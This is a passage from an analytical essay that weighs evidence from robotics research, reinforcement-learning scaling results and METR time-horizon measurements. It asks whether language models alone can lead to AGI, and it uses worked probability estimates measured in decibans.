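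Finally, video leaves out the actions. A film of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed. In 2022 OpenAI worked around this problem for the game Minecraft by training a network on about 2,000 hours of recorded play to infer the key presses and mouse movements behind what appears on screen. It then used that network to label 70,000 hours of online video for another network to imitate. This method is harder to apply to robots, because a robot may have a two-fingered gripper instead of the hands shown in the video.

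### Three designs for a robot controller

A vision-language-action model starts from a language model. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to Google. In April 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, but other software had to move the robot. The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, took an instruction and a camera image as input and output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Its largest version had 55 billion weights and could issue only one to three commands a second.

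The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) relays an objection to this design. The starting model has learned language and the meaning of objects from images paired with text, but it learns about physics only from the actions in robot demonstrations, which are slow and expensive to collect.

World-action models start instead from a video generator, which had to learn how things move in order to predict footage. In a common two-stage version, the network first predicts what the camera will see and then infers actions that would produce it. DreamZero predicts both together, removing noise from the video and the actions in a single process. After the robot carries out a short sequence of actions, the software replaces the predicted frames in the model's cache with the frames the camera recorded, so that prediction errors don't build up. *Action Images* (2026) describes a variant that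 draws the robot's movements as images, which lets the video model control the robot without a separate component for actions.

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun favours, avoids predicting pixels altogether. An encoder E turns a stretch of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it. A predictor P receives the embedding of the visible part x and tries to match the embedding of a hidden part y:

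loss = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

The embedding can leave out the leaves on the tree, so the network doesn't have to predict them. However, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every video the same embedding, and the network would learn nothing. To prevent this, Meta's video versions make E′ a slowly updated copy of E that gradient descent can't adjust directly.

### V-JEPA 2 and human video

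Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of the JEPA design. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3% accuracy on a motion-recognition test. When predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, it included the right action in its top five guesses 39.7% of the time.

To control a robot, the network also has to learn what the robot's own movements do. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the researchers needed only 62 hours of robot recordings for this, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. The robot then receives a picture of the goal. Software tries out many sequences of actions in the model and looks for the one that minimizes

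distance = | predicted embedding after the actions − embedding of the goal picture |

The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. Meta reported that the robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar settings 65% to 80% of the time, with no training on the specific task.

This is strong evidence that watching video can replace most practice, at least for simple handling of objects. For the longer tasks, though, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, so the robot didn't have to work out that it must grasp a cup before moving it. They also connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, so JEPA could become a component of the systems that LeCun expects it to replace.

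Human video can help controllers built on language models too. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, treats a person as one more type of robot body. The researchers fine-tuned a controller on a mixture of human and robot recordings, then tested the robot in situations shown only in the human recordings. Those recordings helped little when the controller's earlier robot training was narrow, but nearly doubled performance when that training covered many tasks, scenes and robot bodies. As the earlier training became more varied, the network's internal representations of human and robot recordings became more alike, although no one had designed a way to match them.

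*PhysBrain* (2025) uses human video at an earlier stage. It converts first-person recordings, which show roughly what a humanoid robot would see, into structured training examples for a vision-and-language model. When later fine-tuned to control a robot, this model needed fewer demonstrations and succeeded more often.

Both results fit the narrow thesis, because people filmed the recordings and the networks trained on them started as models of language and images. A supporter could say that robots had lacked the right kind of human-produced data and that developers are now adding it.

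### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind's newest controller also comes from this family. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The team tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* ("Google launches its strongest robot model"; 宋, 2026). On some of them it succeeded up to twice as often as earlier models.

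The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them in the right containers. One Gemini model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and had dropped only slightly on the real line.

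Google did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line, as 宋 points out. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. Even a true rate of 96% might not be enough in a factory, because a robot handling one bracket a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

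The result is still impressive progress. Gemini Robotics 2, the new model's July 2026 predecessor, had much more uneven scores in Google's own tests. With one type of hand, it unscrewed a light bulb on 92% of attempts but screwed one in on only 36%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag on 44% of attempts. A 96% success rate on one well-practised job is therefore a poor guide to how the new model would do in an ordinary kitchen.

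### A general language model controls a humanoid

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported what general language models could do with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from the same saved files.

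GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks presumably account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes.

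The models did badly at household chores. Across 90 attempts in total, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine. A program written during practice is much more useful for playing the piano than for handling laundry, because piano keys stay in place and a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

An earlier comparison, from October, found the same strengths and weaknesses. Four leading language models were tested on RoboColiseum, a simulated test, and beat dedicated robot controllers at following instructions and at spatial understanding, according to a Chinese account of the results, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four lost to a dedicated controller at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one episode, the model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers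 told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot perfectly with both hands. It could control the robot well enough to do the task, but had failed to apply something it had almost certainly learned from text, that pots are held by their handles.

Results depend heavily on the interface between model and robot. In July 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that frontier models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The models in the Artificial Analysis test worked as coding agents, so their scores partly measure programming skill.

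Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tried to separate the two skills. Its index combines results from many robot benchmarks, and each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. In late November GPT-6.2 Astra was about 800 points ahead of π0, the best controller of October 2024, so its odds of outscoring π0 were about 100 to 1. Language models held the first two places, above every dedicated robot controller. Coding ability explained most of the differences among language models released before October, but Astra was 382 points above what its coding scores predicted and Fable 5.2 was 190 above.

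Playground suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have been fine-tuning their models for robots. If so, the models would still satisfy the competence rule, but the results would be weaker evidence that training on text teaches a model how to move around in the world. Google's and Moonshot's newest general models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, stayed close to the old trend, which suggests that robot skill doesn't automatically improve with every advance in coding.

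Speed is still a serious weakness for language models that control robots. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's comparison, the best language model fully completed one in ten. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in tokens. One roboticist whom Williams interviewed thought that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Another doubted that such a model could take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on the robot itself.

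### Why better robots fit both theses

Robots should improve under the narrow thesis as language models learn to see, plan and write control code, and under the broad-only hypothesis as networks learn from video and from their own movements. Both kinds of progress have happened. Someone might have given steady improvement in robots a probability of 0.9 under the narrow thesis and 0.85 under broad-only, in which case seeing it barely helps them choose between the two. If they gave it 0.7 under the new-ideas hypothesis, it favours the broad thesis over the new-ideas hypothesis by about one deciban.

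The top two places in Playground's index are more informative, because anyone who thought that language models lack physical understanding should have been surprised when they beat dedicated controllers. If that outcome had a probability of 0.4 under the narrow thesis and 0.25 under broad-only, it favours the narrow thesis by two decibans. A much higher figure would be a mistake, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more on a general model than robotics companies can spend on a controller. Language models could therefore be ahead because of their budgets, even if video is better training data.

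### Same robot data, different starting models

A fairer comparison would use the same robot data and computation throughout and vary only whether training starts from a language model, a video model or a network with random weights. If the language model did best, even on physical movements that weren't in the robot data, that would favour the narrow thesis. A widening lead for the video model would favour broad-only, and a win for random weights would be even better evidence for learning from experience alone.

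Researchers have published comparisons for each pair of starting models.

| Starting models compared | Source | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and none | *StarVLA-α* | Training recipe and action component | The random start was much worse on every benchmark |
| Video and none | *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* | Robot videos and camera views | The video start predicted new robot footage much better |
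| Video and language | *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* | About 500 hours of robot data, and training computation | The video start generalized more than twice as well |

*StarVLA-α* (2026) compared robot controllers that started from random weights with controllers that started from two generations of Alibaba's vision-and-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Both pretrained models beat the random start by a wide margin, and stronger starting models generally gave better controllers. A supporter of the narrow thesis would expect better pretraining on human-produced material to improve robot control, as it did here.

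*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports the equivalent result for video. A 14-billion-weight model first trained on general video predicted unseen robot footage with much less error than the same model starting from random weights. But the researchers caution that measuring prediction error can't replace testing whether the robot completes its task.

Both comparisons put the randomly initialized network at a disadvantage, because it was trained only on the robot data, while the other networks also had an enormous amount of pretraining. To test whether pretraining on human material is necessary, researchers would have to train the randomly initialized network on a comparable amount of robot data, and nobody has nearly that much.

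The direct comparison between video and language is the most relevant of the three. DreamZero compares a video-based controller with several language-based ones, all trained on the same robot data. In tests on real robots, the video-based controller generalized more than twice as well to new tasks and environments. This is consistent with the objection in the survey, because the language-based controllers had to learn physics from 500 hours of robot actions, while the video model had already learned something about how objects move.

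At face value, the result strongly favours video, but it favours the broad-only hypothesis much less strongly. Video generators learn largely from footage that people shot and edited, usually paired with captions, and they process instructions with a text encoder. Under a literal reading of the competence rule, this footage is human-produced media, so DreamZero might even count as evidence for the narrow thesis. V-JEPA 2 is a cleaner case because it trained without captions, though people also filmed most of its video. The starting models were also off-the-shelf, so their pretraining used unequal amounts of computation.

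The training goal may also matter as much as the starting model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies one recipe to both language-based and video-based models, with no earlier training on robot data. Each network learns to choose actions and to predict what will happen next, but the robot runs only the part that chooses actions. The researchers conclude that the recipe works for both kinds of starting model. If so, some of the advantage of video-based controllers could come from practice at prediction, which developers can add to a language model. The version built on a video model came within 0.8 points of a rival that was trained on robot data beforehand and generates future video before it acts.

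The three-way test should also prevent controllers from using other information to make up for a weak starting model. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), for example, gave every controller a single camera image and an instruction. It withheld the robot's joint positions and the record of its earlier actions, so that differences in performance would mostly come from the starting model.

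The testers should then report results for unfamiliar instructions and unfamiliar movements separately, because an average could hide opposite results. A language start could easily win when the robot has to work out which object is "the one for soup", while a video start wins when the robot has to fold a towel. The testers should also repeat the test at several sizes. If the video start's lead on unfamiliar movements grew with scale, and adding prediction to the language start didn't close the gap, that result might have a probability of 0.5 under broad-only and 0.2 under the narrow thesis. It would then be four decibans of evidence for broad-only, more than any robot demonstration has provided so far.

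### Does AGI need a body?

Supporters of the narrow thesis who define AGI by cognitive work could reply that this evidence doesn't matter, and they would be largely right. Suppose that by the end of 2029 controllers built on video models can do household chores and those built on language models can't. For someone who includes physical work in AGI, this outcome might have a probability of 0.4 under broad-only and 0.1 under the narrow thesis, which gives six decibans of evidence against the narrow thesis. For someone who defines AGI by cognitive work, the probability under the narrow thesis might be 0.3, which reduces the evidence against it to just over one deciban.

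Robotics results still matter, because much cognitive work requires physical understanding. An engineer at a computer has to foresee that a bracket will bend, and a chemist has to plan an experiment that someone else can carry out. Failures in robotics therefore need sorting by cause. If a language model drops a cup because it takes three seconds to react, that has little bearing on whether it could do an engineer's job. The awkward grip on the cooking pot is more worrying, because the model had the motor control to use the handles but failed to infer that it should.

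The opposite reply is that intelligence requires a body, or at least direct experience of the physical world, so language models can't reach AGI on any definition. LeCun has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

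The comparison shows how much data is available outside text, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall delivers as many bytes as an hour of watching someone cook. People blind from birth reason as well as anyone else without this visual data, although they also learn about objects by touching them and moving around. Leading language models now train on images and other media too, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them.

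Needing physical understanding is different from needing a body. V-JEPA 2 learned nearly everything by watching video and used robot data only to connect what it had learned to a particular arm. If that continues to work for harder tasks, a network could acquire physical understanding with hardly any experience of acting, which would strengthen the case for video and weaken the case for a body. Mowshowitz reported that Claude, which has no body, worked with a mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If that report is correct, not all intellectual work requires a body.

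Researchers could test physical understanding without a robot by showing a system a mechanism it can't have read about and asking what will happen when someone pulls a lever. If language models kept failing this test as they grew, while networks trained mainly on video improved, that would count against the narrow thesis even under the cognitive definition, because predicting what a machine will do is part of an engineer's desk job.

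## What follows if reasoning models keep improving, or stop?

If reasoning models keep improving, the narrow thesis becomes somewhat more probable. If they stop improving while developers still have enough computing power, practice tasks and money, it becomes much less probable. Continued improvement is weaker evidence because years of further progress would also fit the broad-only hypothesis, which doesn't specify when language models will reach their limit.

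### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which turns a language model into a reasoning model, repeats a simple loop. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes several attempts at it, often 16. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the others:

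advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. The software changes the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the incorrect attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model then attempts the next problems.

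The model can learn to solve problems without being shown how. If checking its arithmetic or trying a second method tends to lead to right answers, training makes it do so more often. But the model learns nothing from a problem if its 16 attempts are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. Developers therefore need a constant supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

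Developers can scale up both a reasoning model's training compute and its thinking time, meaning the number of tokens it generates before answering. More training compute lets the model practise more, and developers pay for it once. More thinking time adds to the cost of every answer.

### Why each gain can cost ten times the last

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the return on training compute in a small, controlled setting. They pretrained language models on human chess games, then used RLVR to improve them at chess puzzles. Before the scores began to level off, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same number of percentage points:

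score = starting score + B × log₁₀(compute ÷ starting compute)

The table shows how this affects the compute a lab needs for training, assuming a starting score of 20%, a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase, and reinforcement learning that initially uses 4 units of compute to pretraining's 100. That ratio is close to the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

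| Reinforcement learning compute | Total with pretraining | Score | Total compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 20% | – |
| 40 | 140 | 35% | 1.3 times |
| 400 | 500 | 50% | 3.6 times |
| 4,000 | 4,100 | 65% | 8.2 times |
| 40,000 | 40,100 | 80% | 9.8 times |

The first 15 points add little to total training compute because reinforcement learning starts as a small share of it, but gaining the last 15 multiplies the total by nearly ten.

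These scores match a 2025 estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a gain requiring 100 times as much thinking time typically requires 10,000 times as much training compute. Another version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, gives the underlying figures. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, 100 times more training raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

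Ord concluded that increases in training compute would soon become impractical, and that most further gains from this method would need longer thinking. The cost of longer thinking recurs with every answer. If an answer costs 10 cents, it would cost $10 with 100 times as much thinking.

Reinforcement learning also gets very little information from each attempt. During pretraining, each token can provide up to 16 bits of information early on and a few bits later, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit, even if the model wrote 12,000 tokens to get it.

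### Does training sharpen old abilities or add new ones?

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, its gains should end once the model does those things every time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

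pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 30%, against 1.5% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the first and a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

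Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not explain the result, since 24 of 25 hard questions that a base model had answered correctly had at least one valid chain of reasoning. The researchers limited their conclusion to current methods and thought that more scaling, or training on longer interactions, might do better.

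NVIDIA's ProRL project soon reported the opposite. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's training run as about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 hours of processor time. The resulting 1.5-billion-weight model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivalled larger models on some tests.

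Newer experiments suggest that both groups found real effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared base and trained models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Training usually raised the score for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On a set of programming contests, adding programming problems to the mathematical training data reversed the direction of the change.

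Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster search. A strategy's absence from those 16 attempts doesn't prove that it was new to the model, because a strategy the base model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing.

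The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues are clearer on this point because the researchers could estimate the probability a model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why the score for 16 attempts improved so little.

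For long tasks, the distinction between sharpening and new ability matters less than it seems. If a proof has 1,000 steps and any error is fatal, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete it about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If training raised its reliability to 99.9% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. The model could then prove a theorem that had in practice been out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step. The findings of Yue and colleagues, which later work has partly confirmed, therefore don't show how far the language-model recipe can go.

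### Do the gains have a ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this question. They found that scores on unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems follow an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the training compute, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 hours. The score is 40% after 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million, so the last 900,000 hours add less than four points.

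For their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. But the ceiling depended on how they trained the model. It rose from 52% to 61% in one comparison when they used more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer, and it also rose when they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model surpassed a smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

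Later work makes the ceiling harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues plotted the first 200 steps of two training runs against the logarithm of compute and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line. They then continued the runs to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming began to flatten. Shen and colleagues point out that researchers can't reliably locate a ceiling until training gets close to it.

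Shen and colleagues also found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A lab whose reinforcement learning has stopped helping can therefore pretrain a better base model and start reinforcement learning again from there. Success with RLVR counts as evidence for the narrow thesis because, in these experiments, reinforcement learning from a poorly pretrained model gained little.

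### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

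where t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, not that it works for five hours itself.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these results put the horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

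The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) acknowledged that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

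Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is also not equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the growth in the chart's early years easier, but not the growth in 2026, which was all at longer lengths.

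The strongest doubts concern ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday research tasks are messier than METR's and harder to check, so part of this gap reflects how well trained skills carry over to them. OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October, though more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap doesn't show that progress has stopped.

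### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics suits RLVR unusually well because a proof checker can judge an argument of any length. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them. Nearly half the papers included computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

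Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how tightly waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), eight days after the models found it, and also published a version in the proof language Lean. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that controls how prime numbers are distributed.

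These proofs refute any claim that reasoning models can only repeat solutions from their training data. They are good but not overwhelming evidence for the narrow thesis. Someone in late 2024 might have given a language model a 15% chance of solving a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if the narrow thesis was true, and a 6% chance if only the broad thesis was. The result would then favour the narrow thesis by a ratio of 2.5, or 4 decibans. The 6% isn't close to zero because a sceptic such as Byrnes could accept that language models combine known concepts very well.

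### Forecasts that scaling was ending

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He was describing one stage of training and expected researchers to find something else to scale. Many commentators took this to mean that language models in general had reached their limit, although reasoning models were already becoming the main source of progress.

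The following August, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps either. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by then. They hadn't, although they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. METR's latest figure corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days.

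*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth of ten times a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The last rows of the table above show this effect. There was no sign of it by November, though the forecast has another year to run. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how her January forecast turned out too low. She had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week.

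Ord's estimate of how much compute gains require has held up better than the slowdown it seemed to imply. Shen and colleagues also found that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. But labs could also make progress by starting from better base models and using more efficient training methods, neither of which is part of a comparison between training compute and thinking time. Labs disclose so little that outsiders can't tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from each source.

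### Why it has worked, and where it might stop

In the September 2026 discussion that Patel hosted, Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill tried to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than most people in the field had expected a year earlier. In 张's account, Millidge answered that a model that learns by imitating written solutions has to match every token, including many that don't matter, which makes the useful signal hard to separate from the noise. Reinforcement learning provides only one bit, but it is the bit developers care about. That can be enough because the model has already learned most of what it needs earlier in training.

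O'Neill described how a model may succeed at a single task 0.5% of the time for a long while and then improve quickly to 90%. The training loop may explain this pattern. At 0.5%, there is only an 8% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. Once successes become more common, nearly every batch contains some and learning speeds up. Because different tasks reach this point at different times, the average success rate can rise smoothly. If this is right, steady progress depends on having new tasks that the model is just beginning to solve.

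Schulman pointed out that models trained this way lose variety, and that in fiction they reuse the same themes and character names. Cheng and colleagues measured a similar drop in the number of strategies models use per question. This matters for further progress because a model that keeps trying the same approach is less likely to find an unusual one that training can reward.

Patel asked what technical reason could explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Millidge imagined models that excelled at every task people had turned into a benchmark or practice environment, but still failed at real work. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. Schulman expected each new model to keep amazing people at first, then seem rather dumb after a month because its judgement and ability to check itself had not kept up.

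O'Neill's answer is the most useful for separating the two theses. He compared AI with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on a series of separate inventions. Pretraining ran into diminishing returns, reinforcement learning brought new gains, and those gains may shrink too. The next invention might be another addition to the present recipe, as reinforcement learning was, which would probably leave the narrow thesis intact. Or researchers might have to give up gradient descent and neural networks altogether, which would refute the broad thesis. O'Neill doubted that language models could find the next invention themselves if it was too far from the current approach.

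Millidge also thought that if progress leveled off, heavy regulation was a more likely cause than any technical limit. A halt caused by regulation would give us almost no evidence about what language models can do.

### Why good years and bad years count differently

Suppose that, barring interference from outside the technology, reasoning models have a 95% chance of clearly improving in any given year if the narrow thesis is true and an 80% chance if broad-only is true. The second figure is high because a method that can't reach AGI can still have a lot of room to improve. A year of clear improvement then favours the narrow thesis by a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 0.7 decibans. A year without it has a probability of 5% under the narrow thesis and 20% under broad-only, so it favours broad-only by a ratio of 4, or 6 decibans, which is enough to cancel about eight years of improvement.

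Each additional good year is probably even weaker evidence than the one before. After five, a supporter of broad-only should conclude that any limit is further away than it seemed, and should put the probability of another good year above 80%. Good years can't settle the matter until the models are so capable that people agree they are AGI.

How much evidence a bad year provides depends on its cause. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that regulation, a financial crisis or a chip shortage halts progress, whichever thesis is true. The probability of a bad year is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% under the narrow thesis and 1 − 0.9 × 0.80 = 28% under broad-only. For someone who knows only that progress has stopped, the evidence falls from 6 decibans to about 3, and it falls to zero if they learn that a chip shortage was the cause.

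### What a clean stall would look like

A clean stall is one in which the language-model recipe received everything it needed and still stopped improving. Several conditions would have to hold:

- Training compute rose at least tenfold, and preferably a hundredfold, while models improved much less than the earlier trend predicted. If each gain costs ten times the last, a lab whose budget stays the same should expect almost no improvement even if the narrow thesis is true.
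- Labs scaled up pretraining as well. Millidge expects a model to level off eventually if developers keep training it from the same base, so a plateau on an old base model shows only that they need a new one.
- Developers still had suitable practice tasks, which the models solved some of the time but not always. They also gave the models more time to think.
- Several labs with different training methods had the same experience. A single lab might have a fault in its software, like the rounding errors that lowered the ceiling in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues.
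- The tests had room for higher scores. Cotra warned in March that METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- Labs were not holding back their best models. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model that the public couldn't use, so public models could stand still while private ones improved.

For example, METR's trend would put the time horizon at roughly three working months by the end of 2027. There would be a clean stall if the horizon were still about two weeks at the end of 2028, on a new set of tasks with measured human times, even though three leading labs had each increased reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold and pretraining compute tenfold, and if all three reported that their internal models had stopped improving too.

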